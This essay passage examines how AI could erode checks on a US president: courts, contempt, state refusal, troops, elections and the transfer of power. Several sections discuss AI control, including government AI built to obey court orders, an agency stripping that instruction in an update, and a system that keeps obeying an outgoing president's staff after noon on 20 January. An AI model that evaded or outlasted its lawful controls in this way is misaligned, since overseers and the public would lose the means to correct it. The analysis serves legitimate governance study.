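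Judges also tend to defer to presidents on national security. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) treats *Youngstown*, *Hamdi* and *Boumediene* as famous exceptions to a pattern of deference that runs from the Civil War to the travel bans of Trump's first term. Rozenshtein argues that the system could tolerate this deference because real emergencies were rare and temporary. AI-assisted attacks on power grids and banks could make them continuous, and the president's own AI systems might determine that an emergency exists. The tariff ruling is some evidence against his view, since the justices did not defer simply because the president invoked an emergency. But tariffs are taxes, which judges understand far better than cyber defence.

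A further difficulty is what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box." As Rozenshtein explains it, the inner box is the AI, because even its designers can't fully explain why it reached a particular decision. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps courts, Congress and the public from examining the system.

Judges can sometimes get past government secrecy, for instance by reading classified documents in private, but that would not show them how an AI system reached its answer. A judge who doubts a human analyst can put the analyst under oath and ask why a name is on a list, whereas an AI system's account of its reasons may not describe what actually produced the answer. How much this matters depends on the legal claim. If the government locks someone up without a hearing, a court can rule that unlawful without knowing how the software reached its answer. But if the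 claim is that officials chose a target because of race or political opinions, the court has to determine why they chose that target.

A plaintiff who gets past all of this may win protection only for themselves. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which bar the government from applying a policy to anyone. An injunction may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Class actions and suits by states can still protect many people, and the court left open whether judges may strike down a regulation entirely.

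AI makes the narrower rule, which protects only the plaintiffs, more convenient for the government. Officials sometimes drop a policy to avoid the confusion of treating forty plaintiffs differently from everyone else. With AI, they can reliably exempt those forty people and keep applying the policy to millions of others.

### When enforcement is no longer scarce

Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review such a refusal. One of its main reasons was that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge where its limited staff and money will do the most good.

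AI would weaken that reason. If an agency could investigate every violation at almost no cost, it would not need to ignore some to save staff time. Rozenshtein expects presidents to use this capacity to enforce laws completely, and perhaps to argue that their constitutional duty to "take care" that the laws are executed requires it. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offences, so complete enforcement would make the law much harsher than Congress intended.

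Selective enforcement threatens the other checks more than complete enforcement, which would at least treat the president's friends and enemies alike. Selective enforcement is already hard to challenge in court. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before a court will order the government to hand over its files. Few defendants have managed that. An AI system that screened everyone would leave a record of exactly who was spared, which would be the best evidence such a defendant could hope for, if a judge were willing to order its release. Courts could reasonably revise both doctrines once a shortage of staff no longer limits enforcement, but none has yet.

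### Contempt with hardly any punishment

*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo 2018) investigates how often courts hold federal agencies in contempt and what happens when they do. Published appeals contain little on the subject, so Parrillo and a research team searched a database of court opinions. Of more than 12,000 results, about 650 considered contempt against an agency at all seriously, and 67 of those contained a contempt finding. The team then searched trial courts' docket sheets going back to about 1990 and found 1,437 suits in which somebody had started contempt proceedings, or about one a week. This search added another 15 contempt findings.

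Punishment almost never followed. Judges tried to fine agencies on thirteen occasions, and higher courts or similar bodies blocked the fines in all but three minor cases. In four cases a judge jailed an official, never for more than a few hours, or credibly threatened to. The most dramatic was in 1951, when an appeals court came within two days of jailing Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, before the Supreme Court stepped in. (He is also the Sawyer of the steel case.)

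Yet agencies mostly obeyed, and they often hurried to comply as soon as someone asked for a contempt finding. Parrillo attributes this to shame. Federal officials work among people who think it disgraceful to disobey a court, and a contempt finding exposes them to all of those people at once. Most agencies also have to use Justice Department lawyers, who need to keep their credibility with judges they will appear before again.

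Parrillo acknowledges that shame has limits as a sanction. It works only while disobedience looks rare, and in 2018 Parrillo already worried that members of one party might stop seeing any disgrace in a finding against their own side. Shame also requires a person who can feel it, and if an AI agent carries out a forbidden transfer, the only people left to shame are the officials who instruct it. Those officials are more likely than a career database administrator to be the president's political allies.

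The formal penalties for defying a court are weak against a president determined to resist. Baude and colleagues point out that a judge normally refers criminal contempt to a federal prosecutor, who works for the executive, and that the president can pardon anyone convicted. The president can't pardon civil contempt, which uses fines or jail to force compliance, but higher courts may not support a trial judge who imposes them.

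### How often the government disobeyed

Several groups have tried to count violations since January 2025, and their figures differ mainly because they count different things.

The Washington Post examined 337 lawsuits against the Trump administration in July 2025. Judges had ruled against it in 165, and in 57 of those (about 35 per cent) it was accused of defying or frustrating the court, according to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*. These accusations do not establish that it did so. None of the judges had imposed a punishment to force compliance, according to Truthout's *Trump White House Refuses to Abide by 1 in 3 Court Orders*.

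The Associated Press used a stricter test and counted only lawsuits in which a judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports 31 such lawsuits over policy in the administration's first 15 months, about one in eight of the policy lawsuits in which courts had blocked its actions. Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations over the full term of any other recent president. Twenty-two of the judges who found violations were Democratic appointees and seven were Republican appointees.

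Immigration detention cases produced far more violations of court orders. In the winter of 2025–26 the government sent about 3,000 immigration agents to Minnesota, and detainees filed hundreds of habeas petitions. On 28 January Patrick Schiltz, chief judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, attached to an order in *Juan T.R. v. Noem* (2026) a list of 96 court orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated in 74 cases since New Year's Day. Schiltz warned that busy judges had compiled the list in a hurry and had surely made mistakes.

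The US attorney for Minnesota, Daniel Rosen, replied that the list was "far beyond the pale of accuracy". His office had checked the first 12 cases, one of which was a duplicate, and said that six of the other 11 involved no violation. Schiltz had every judge recheck the cases and law clerks check them again. Rosen was right that the list contained errors, but correcting them hardly changed the total. In February the federal district court in Minnesota published the corrected count of 97 orders in 66 cases. It added 113 more orders in another 77 cases, most of them violated after the first list appeared.

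The legal publication Lawfare has the widest count of cases in which the government disobeyed court orders. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) listed 300 immigration cases in April, two thirds of them from Minnesota. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) put the total at 1,444 by December. *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counted 100,793 habeas cases filed by immigrants between January 2025 and then, so Lawfare's total is about 1.4 per cent of them.

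The true rate is probably well above that. After a judge in New Jersey ordered the government to search its own files, the government reported 52 violations across 547 cases, or nearly one for every ten cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*. Some of these violations don't appear in the court record of the case, so no outside search could have found them. New Jersey may have been worse than average, but its count is the best evidence of what a full search would find.

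None of these counts include orders that judges never issued because they expected the government to ignore them. In 1942, while the Supreme Court was considering the military trial of eight Nazi saboteurs, the attorney general warned two justices that President Roosevelt might execute the men whatever the court decided. The court let the trial go ahead. If courts order less as presidents become stronger, recorded compliance could rise even though courts are constraining presidents less.

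### Defiance, delay and overload

The word "violation" covers both a report filed an hour late and a deportation that a judge had forbidden. The table below breaks down Lawfare's first 300 cases, some of which appear in more than one row.

| What the government failed to do | Cases |
|---|---|
| File papers or updates on time | 143 |
| Release the detainee on time | 110 |
| Release the detainee without extra conditions | 50 |
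| Keep the detainee in the court's district | 49 |
| Return the detainee's property | 49 |
| Bring the detainee back to the court's district | 36 |
| Hand over evidence | 33 |
| Hold a bond hearing | 30 |
| Leave the detainee in the country | 8 |

Much of this looks like overload, because the government had sent agents to Minnesota without enough lawyers to handle the lawsuits that would obviously follow. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges eventually got compliance in almost every case, usually by threatening contempt, though hardly anyone faced consequences for the original violation. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* counts a transfer as a violation unless the order clearly came after it, so a few of the 49 may not have been violations.

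Delay is harder to judge because it can be a tactic. The government wrongly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in March 2025. In April the Supreme Court told it to "facilitate" his release, but officials repeatedly said he would never come back. In June the government brought him back to face criminal charges. Baude and colleagues use the case to show both the weakness and the power of court orders.

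The government very rarely defies a court openly, by admitting that an order binds it and refusing to obey. No administration official has taken that position in court. In answer to questions from five justices, the solicitor general, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, promised that the government would respect the court's judgments.

More often, the administration has interpreted court orders in ways that let it carry on. When a judge barred the Department of Homeland Security from tying disaster grants to states' help with immigration enforcement, the department kept the condition on some grants, to take effect if a higher court overruled him. The judge, a George W. Bush appointee, called this "ham-handed". After another judge ruled against a policy of holding immigrants without bond, a senior Justice Department official said the ruling wasn't binding, and the detentions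 continued.

A party has to obey a court order until a court suspends or overturns it, so a later win does not excuse earlier disobedience. The administration's defenders say it was right on the law. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told the Associated Press that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". Higher courts sided with the administration, at least in part, in 15 of the 31 lawsuits. The White House promised to comply with "lawful court rulings", which leaves open who decides whether a ruling is lawful.

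Some violations look deliberate. The government deported one asylum seeker, aged 19, to El Salvador twice, and the second deportation broke three court orders. In September 2026 a judge whom Trump had appointed found the government in contempt over it, according to Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026).

AI could get rid of most of the overload. Software can file a status report on time, find a driver's license in a property store and send a release instruction to a jail in Texas. This would help detainees and make the remaining violations easier to interpret. Parrillo (2019) found that the central problem in compliance disputes is that judges can't see why an agency is falling short or whether it could do more. An agency with almost unlimited AI labour could no longer blame a staff shortage.

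### Lawyers, marshals and grand jurors

Government lawyers have been leaving. Reuters counted in July 2025 that 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the Federal Programs Branch, the Justice Department unit that defends presidential policies in court, had left since the 2024 election or planned to leave. In Minnesota, Schiltz wrote that the department had put its lawyers in an "impossible position" and that many had resigned, including Ana Voss, whom the judges had thanked for struggling to get ICE to obey court orders.

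When they leave, judges lose a source of candid information. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a lawyer for the department, admitted in court that Abrego Garcia's deportation had been a mistake, and the department fired him. In February 2026 Julie Le, an ICE lawyer on loan to the Minnesota prosecutors, told a judge she wished he would hold her in contempt so that she could get a full night's sleep. She said that getting the agency to correct its errors was like pulling teeth.

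AI can already do much of government lawyers' drafting. A lawyer must still make a reasonable inquiry into the contents of each court filing and sign it, and state bars can discipline government lawyers. But one lawyer could sign filings that fifty used to write, so their department would need only one person willing to defend a policy. Judges may respond by believing less of what they read. They normally presume that officials have acted properly, but Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed more than 60 cases by November 2025 in which courts had distrusted the government's information, up from about 35 in September.

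Although US marshals belong to the Justice Department, a statute requires them to execute all federal court orders, and rank-and-file deputies have legal protection against dismissal without cause. Parrillo found no sign that any president since the Civil War had ordered marshals not to enforce a court order. A robot under the attorney general's control could physically make an arrest, or be ordered not to, but procedural rules provide for civil contempt to be enforced by people, namely a marshal, a deputy or "a person specially appointed for that purpose". Some scholars read the last phrase as letting a judge bypass the marshals, but no judge has tried this against a resisting federal government.

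Grand jurors have the strongest legal protection against replacement. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't try anyone for a serious federal crime until a grand jury approves the charge. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, and at least 12 must agree. They hear only the prosecutor's side and nearly always approve the charge. In 2010 they refused in 11 of about 162,000 federal cases.

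In 2025 grand juries began refusing to indict in politically charged cases. One in Washington refused to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer while Trump had forces deployed in the city. In December two grand juries in Virginia, within about a week of each other, refused to indict Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump for fraud. In February 2026 another grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video reminding soldiers that they could refuse illegal orders.

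The James case also needed a willing prosecutor. The administration forced out the US attorney, who had doubted the evidence, and replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer to Trump who had never been a prosecutor. She got an indictment, but a judge dismissed it because her appointment was unlawful. AI could have drafted the indictment in minutes, but a lawfully appointed government lawyer would still have had to sign it, and 12 grand jurors would have had to vote for it.

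Prosecutors can get round a grand jury's refusal to indict, however. They can try another grand jury or bring a minor charge that doesn't need one, as they did with the sandwich thrower, whom a trial jury then acquitted. Grand juries also have no say over tax audits, cancelled visas, frozen grants or immigration detention, so a government with plenty of AI labour could use those to harass people instead.

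### Acting before a judge can

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI systems could act too quickly, and on too large a scale, for courts to stop them in time. People whose rights the government had violated could only sue afterwards, and damages are hard to win from the federal government and may not repair the harm.

Immigration agents have come close to this without AI. At 10:06 one morning in January 2026, a Minnesota judge forbade ICE to move a man identified as Enrique L. out of the state. ICE moved him at 2:10 that afternoon. In another case, a judge ordered the government at 2:23 p.m. to give 72 hours' notice before moving a detainee, and ICE took him to Texas the same day. An AI system that received the first order directly might well have kept Enrique L. in Minnesota, because it could have read the order well before 2:10. But a system working for an agency that wanted him out of the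 state could have moved him before the judge ruled.

Judges have responded by acting earlier. Litigation Conferences' *Habeas Corpus in Real Time* describes a Minnesota order that barred the government from transferring a man while his habeas petition was pending and required it to bring him back if it had already moved him. The federal court in Maryland went further in May 2025 with a standing order that automatically barred the government from deporting anyone for about two business days after they filed a habeas petition. The administration sued all 15 of the court's judges over the order, and a Trump-appointed judge from Virginia dismissed the suit.

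An automatic order of this kind takes effect as soon as the computer records the petition. Courts could use the same method against AI-run programmes by requiring a delay before certain actions take effect. But they would have to know in advance which actions to cover, and somebody would have to bring a case.

Courts can also do more when an action can be reversed. If an AI system wrongly cancelled 100,000 people's benefits in a minute, a judge could order the agency to restore them, and the system's speed would help the court, because it could probably restore them within the hour. No order can bring back someone a drone has killed, or make an agency's staff forget what they have read in a journalist's messages. A deportation is only partly reversible, because the United States may need another government's cooperation to get the person back.

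People challenging the government can use AI too. Pompilio and Wittes had Anthropic's Claude write programs to search every available federal docket for violations, and people then checked each case. A small publication could not once have done work on that scale. A detainee's lawyer could have AI draft a petition while the client was still in transit.

Faster petitions help only if judges keep up. There are fewer than 700 federal district judgeships, so the habeas cases since January 2025 come to roughly 150 each, on top of the judges' other cases. Astudillo (2026) analysed more than 70,000 of these habeas cases in *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained*. Courts in Minnesota often decided in less than two weeks, even during the surge, while judges in Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more. Some of that gap must come from how judges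 choose to manage their cases, which better software would not change. AI could help clerks summarise filings and draft orders, but people must still decide the cases, because the Constitution gives that power to judges who hold office "during good Behaviour".

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether engineers could design government AI to comply with court orders automatically. That would suit precise orders, such as one to keep a named man in Minnesota. But Baude and colleagues explain that judges sometimes choose vague words on purpose, because a detailed order is easier to evade or because a vague one can avoid a confrontation. The word "facilitate" in the Abrego Garcia case may have been chosen for the second reason. An AI agent that received that order would have to ask somebody what it meant, and by default it would ask the agency. The agency would also control the software, so it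 could remove the instruction to obey courts in an update unless the law gave someone else the power to stop it.

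## States and elections

A state that objects to a federal programme can sometimes resist it without going to court, by refusing to help. Many federal programmes work badly without state help.

### The right to refuse

In 1993 Congress ordered local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until the attorney general built a national computer system, which was due by November 1998. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the federal government may not make state officers carry out a federal programme. They reasoned that federal power would grow "immeasurably" if Washington could take over the police of 50 states without paying for them. They also thought the law weakened the president, because it relied on thousands of sheriffs whom no president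 could control to carry out a federal statute.

In *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this anti-commandeering rule to state legislatures. Congress had forbidden states to legalise sports betting, and the law's defenders argued that forbidding a state to act was different from ordering it to act. The Court called the distinction "empty". It said the rule protects individuals by dividing power, lets voters see which government to blame, and makes Congress consider whether what it wants is worth the money, because Congress has to pay for it.

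AI threatens the financial check that states impose when they refuse to help enforce federal law. If software makes enforcement nearly free, a state's refusal adds little to federal costs. Under *Murphy*, Congress may also let a state choose between running a federal programme itself and leaving the federal government to run it. Many states now choose to run such programmes, which the federal government would struggle to staff on its own. With enough AI labour, it could run them without the states' help.

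The rule has other gaps. Congress can still offer states money for their help, as Teaching American History notes. *Printz* also left open whether Congress may order states only to hand over information, which is the kind of help an AI system would need most.

Seventeen months after the sheriffs won, the FBI's computer system started up and the federal government no longer needed them for gun background checks. The system now completes more than 90 percent of FBI background checks immediately, according to Everytown. But it searches records that state and local governments supply, and in some states, state staff do the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*. In 2015 a man was able to buy a pistol because his check was still unresolved after three business days, and he used it to murder nine people in a Charleston church. The system had replaced the sheriffs'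 clerical work, but it still depended on the quality of records kept by others.

### Six local officers for every federal one

*Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison, 2026) reports that the federal government had 133,798 full-time law enforcement officers in the 2023 fiscal year, including 46,047 at Customs and Border Protection and 12,318 at ICE. The administration said in January 2026 that ICE had grown to 22,000 officers and agents. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021, updated May 2026) puts the number of sworn state and local officers at about 770,000 in 2024, or nearly six for every federal officer in the 2023 count.

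During the surge in Minnesota, it took about 3,000 immigration agents to police one medium-sized state. Doing the same in all 50 states at once would take about 150,000, more than all the federal officers counted in 2023, including prison guards and the Secret Service.

ICE therefore relies on local jails. For example, when the police arrest someone for driving without a licence, the jail can hold that person until ICE comes. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Hiding in Plain Sight*, 45 per cent of ICE's arrests between 20 January and 26 June 2025 were transfers from local jails. Sawyer (2025) found that in May 2025 most ICE arrests in Texas and Florida happened in jails, while most in California and Massachusetts, which limit cooperation with ICE, happened elsewhere.

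The Washington Examiner's *State by state* reports that ICE arrested more than 94,000 people in Texas from January 2025 to 10 March 2026 and about 33,500 in California, though California has more residents without legal status. Andrew Arthur, a former immigration judge, told the paper that California's policies caused the gap because ICE had to send extra staff to find people whom jails had released. The two states differ in other ways too, so policy probably doesn't explain the whole gap. "Sanctuary" states also cooperate with ICE more than the label suggests. A New York Times review of 18 of them, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that all but one had sharply increased the number of people passing each month from state and local custody to ICE.

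Many local governments want to help with federal immigration enforcement. FWD.us' *Force Multiplier* counted 1,372 agreements under which local agencies assist ICE by late January 2026, up from 135 a year earlier. Most follow the task force model. OPB's *Little-used ICE agreements with local police have exploded under Trump* (2026) explains that this model lets officers question and arrest people for immigration violations on ordinary patrol. The anti-commandeering rule protects states that want to refuse, but it doesn't stop others from volunteering.

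### Finding people and arresting them

Rozenshtein imagines a single AI system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an order for each person. ICE officers then carry out the orders. One of those people might live in a California city whose jail does not cooperate with ICE.

The system finds a record of his arrival but none of his departure, then looks for his address. Much of this already exists. ICE has built a large database from federal, state, local and commercial records, and its contractor Palantir draws on sources such as Medicaid and the tax agency to build a profile of each person, according to the University of Michigan (2026). heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system* reports that Palantir also has a contract of about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. According to the American Immigration Council's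 *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*, ImmigrationOS helps decide whom to remove first, tracks who has left voluntarily and manages each case through to deportation. The Department of Homeland Security has also awarded 13 companies contracts worth up to $1.2 billion to locate people who are hard to find, and The Marshall Project (2026) reports that these companies increasingly use AI.

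California can stop its own agencies from giving ICE a person's address, but ICE may still get the same records through companies that resell data, as TechSpot points out. Federal law is a better obstacle. A judge ruled that the IRS had broken the law by giving taxpayers' details to Homeland Security, and barred further access.

No state employee has had to help so far, but now several officers have to go to the address, wait for him and arrest him. Someone has to guard him, an immigration judge has to hear his case if he contests his deportation, his home country has to agree to take him, and a crew has to fly him there. The immigration judge works for the Justice Department and is easier to replace than a tenured federal judge, while the foreign government is harder to replace than any of these people.

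Suppose, using invented figures, that a street arrest takes 10 hours of desk work and 10 officer-hours in the field, while collecting someone from a jail takes 2 officer-hours. A thousand officers working 40-hour weeks could then make 2,000 street arrests a week, or 20,000 jail pickups. If AI did all the desk work, they could make 4,000 street arrests. That is a big gain for ICE, but officers could still collect five times as many people per hour from cooperative jails, and better software could not narrow that gap until machines also did the field work.

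Actual arrests rose by more than this. According to Blair and Hausman (2026), ICE arrests more than quadrupled between the last six months of the Biden administration and January 2026, while transfers from jails and prisons only doubled. Better databases may have helped, but so did thousands of extra agents and a willingness to arrest people whom earlier administrations would have left alone. A president can therefore also bypass the states by hiring more federal agents.

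### Soldiers with two commanders

Presidents can also send troops. The National Guard is a part-time force that normally answers to state governors, but federal law lets the president take command of it in some circumstances. In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids, President Trump took control of about 4,000 members of the California Guard over the governor's objection and sent them to Los Angeles with 700 marines. That autumn he tried to do the same in Portland and Chicago. The governors of Oregon and Illinois refused to cooperate, and the governor of Texas lent soldiers instead.

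Judges blocked both deployments. The Portland judge, Karin Immergut, was a Trump appointee. The statute Trump relied on applies when the president cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces", which the administration took to mean federal civilian officers. In *Trump v. Illinois*, on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the phrase probably means the army. On that reading, the president can call up the Guard under this statute only where he could lawfully use the army to enforce the law and the army would not be enough. Such cases are rare, because an 1878 statute generally forbids using the army as police. On 31 December, Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

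That was a clear win for the states, but troops stayed in Washington, which is not a state, and in cities such as Memphis where the governor wanted them. The ruling also did not cover the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use the army against serious unrest. Trump threatened in January 2026 to use the act in Minnesota but did not do so during the surge there.

Governors have a hold over the National Guard because its members live in the state, have jobs there and take orders from the governor for most of the year. Pentagon robots would have no such ties, and a president could use them instead of borrowing Guard troops from another state, such as Texas. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 would probably still apply, since it punishes whoever "uses" the army to execute the laws, which describes the person giving the order. But a president who ignored the law would no longer have to worry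 that soldiers from Illinois might refuse to point rifles at people in Chicago.

### State AI laws

States can also regulate the companies that build AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York passed a similar law that December. A whistleblower rule like California's matters a good deal if leaks from inside government become rarer.

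The federal government has tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but in July the Senate removed that provision from the bill by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed in December. Trump then signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration thought too onerous. The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do it by statute.

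Congress can override state law, but under *Murphy* the override must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors. A statute that told legislatures not to pass AI laws would resemble the betting law that the justices struck down in that case. One that gave AI companies a federal right to operate under federal rules alone would probably survive. Good drafting could therefore solve the legal problem. So far, the states have been protected mainly because so many senators from both parties refused to vote for an override.

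States also cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, however they draft their laws. California's SB 53 binds private laboratories, but it would not cover a laboratory that the federal government nationalised, or the most sensitive work if that moved into a federal agency.

### Land and power

States and counties seem to have strong power over where an AGI project can put its computers. Local governments decide what anyone may build on private land. State commissions regulate the utilities that sell the electricity, and state or local agencies issue most permits for air pollution and water. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, though many were only delayed.

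But a company building data centres needs only one willing state. If it meets resistance in Virginia, it can go to Texas, whereas ICE has to find people where they live. States mostly compete for data centres by offering tax breaks. Equipment can also be running before a permit is issued. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis site for about a year before the county health department gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

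A government-run project could avoid many state and local restrictions by building on federal land, where local zoning does not bind federal agencies. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centres. Such a site may still buy power from a local utility, but the energy secretary can order power plants to keep running in an emergency. In 2025 he used that authority to stop a Michigan coal plant from closing. States can still make an AGI project slower and more expensive. A coalition of all the states with spare electricity might do more, but nothing suggests that one is forming.

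### Who runs an election

Elections restrain a president only if officials run the vote honestly, voters can find out what the government has done, and a president who loses leaves office. AI affects each of these conditions differently.

About 10,000 local offices run American elections, and they used roughly 775,000 poll workers in 2020. The Constitution lets the states set the rules for congressional elections and lets Congress change them. Congress can also tell state officials how to run federal elections, so the anti-commandeering rule gives states little protection from Congress. The states do have protection from the president, because the Constitution gives him no role in running these elections.

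President Trump tested the limits of presidential power over elections in March 2025. He signed an order that would have required people registering with the federal voter form to provide documents proving citizenship, and that threatened to withhold money from states that count postal ballots arriving after election day. Judges in Washington, D.C., Massachusetts and Washington state blocked the main parts. In one of those cases, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the power over federal elections belongs to Congress and the states, not the president. Bills to require proof of citizenship passed the House in 2025 and in February 2026, but had stalled in the Senate by spring 2026.

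The administration also wanted the states' voter lists, including partial social security numbers. Some Republican-led states handed theirs over. The Justice Department sued more than 20 others, and early in 2026 judges in California, Oregon and Michigan dismissed its cases. The Michigan judge was another Trump appointee. In March 2026 Trump signed a second order. It told federal agencies to compile lists of citizens in each state and told the Postal Service to use approved lists when delivering ballots. States and Democratic groups sued within days.

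The lists matter more for AI than the documents do. With a complete national list, a federal computer could do much of the work of deciding who may vote, which thousands of registrars do now. Texas tried a small version of this in 2025, when it ran its roughly 18 million registered voters through a federal citizenship database and got back 2,724 "potential noncitizens". County officials checked these voters and found that some had already shown proof of citizenship when they got a driving licence. An automated system could have removed those voters from the rolls before anyone checked.

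Federal agents can also seize ballots. In January 2026 the FBI searched an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, with a magistrate's warrant and removed the 2020 ballots. Those ballots could no longer affect who held office, so a seizure during a count would be far more serious. A Civil War-era statute makes it a crime for federal officials to station "troops or armed men" at a polling place, but a court would have to decide whether that covers an armed robot.

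State control of elections does not guarantee that they are fair, because states can use it to help the president. In August 2025 the Texas legislature redrew its congressional districts at Trump's urging to win up to five more Republican seats, and California's voters responded by approving a new map that favoured Democrats. Trump pressed Indiana's Republican legislature to redraw its districts too, and several senators received threats, but in December the state senate rejected the plan by 31 to 19, with 21 Republicans voting against it. Software could have drawn the map in seconds, but the plan still needed legislators' votes.

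### What voters hear

Rozenshtein worries that the government could use AI to shape what voters know when they vote. The First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech, but until now the cost of staff and airtime has limited how much it could say. He imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 during which an AI system sends a worried parent in Ohio messages about threats to police funding and sends the law student next door messages about partisan witch hunts. The system adjusts the messages based on which ones work, while officials pressure social media companies to make news of the congressional hearings harder to find.

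Two large experiments from 2025 give some idea of how well such messages might work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive set-up moved them by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. A conversation with a leading model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Models became more persuasive but less accurate when the researchers trained them to persuade or told them to pack in facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little, which counts against the part of Rozenshtein's scenario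 in which neighbours receive different stories.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested AI persuasion about real candidates. Two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. The effects were around 10 points in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). People hold firmer views about Trump than about most politicians or policies, which may be why the American effects were smaller.

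Neither experiment tested government propaganda. The researchers paid people to have a conversation that most voters would leave after one message. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, nobody argued the other side, and the change was in their survey answers. A government might persuade fewer people, because they would distrust it, or more, because it could repeat its message for years. The experiments also did not test the other half of Rozenshtein's worry, that people never hear about the scandal. To hide news, a government would need the press and social media companies to cooperate, or would need to control them.

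Small effects can still decide close elections. If a campaign gets one voter in ten to talk to its AI, and one in twenty of those voters switches to its side, half a per cent of the electorate has switched. That moves the margin by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by less than that. But nothing here supports the repeated landslides that the scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends on.

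### What a new Congress can do

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted for every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate. Control of a chamber matters for oversight because the majority's committee chairs decide what to investigate and can issue subpoenas. Members of the minority can write letters, which agencies often ignore. Either chamber can also refuse to pass a spending bill unless the bill sets conditions on how agencies use AI.

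Democrats had this power after they won the House in 2018, with discouraging results. In April 2019 a House committee requested Trump's tax returns under a statute that says the Treasury "shall" provide them. The administration refused, the committee sued, and it received the returns in November 2022, nearly two years after Trump left office. A committee seeking the logs of a classified AI system in 2027 would have to rely on a weaker statute and solve a harder technical problem.

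Whatever the election result, Congress would still need people who can read those logs. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Rozenshtein suggests bringing it back. A hostile majority could start by hiring more experts for its own committees, which would take money but not the president's goodwill.

AI might also weaken Congress's power over spending. When Congress does not pass a budget, much of the government shuts down, and the pressure to settle comes partly from unpaid staff. During the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, so many air traffic controllers stayed home that the government had to cut flights. An agency that had paid for its AI a year in advance could keep most of its work going and wait out a shutdown. The law restricts what agencies may do without an appropriation, but the executive would have to enforce that law against itself.

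### Leaving office

The result of the 2020 election depended on a few people who refused to change it. On 2 January 2021, Trump called Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who ran elections in Georgia, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes. Raffensperger refused. Four days later, Vice-President Mike Pence declined to reject electoral votes when Congress counted them. AI will not take over either job soon, because the law assigns both to specific officials.

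The greater danger comes after the election. A president's term ends at noon on 20 January, even if the president objects. Soldiers, bodyguards and officials then start taking orders from the new president because they all recognise the same winner. An AI system would need to be instructed to make the same switch. If its owner is listed only as "the president" and the outgoing president's staff hold the passwords, it may keep following their orders after noon.

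Engineers could design the system in advance so that control passes automatically to whomever Congress has certified as the winner. Such a system would be more dependable than a general with political ambitions. It would be less useful if the result were disputed and two sets of officials each produced a certificate. The outgoing administration would also have had four years to change the rule.

### Taxes, labour and oil

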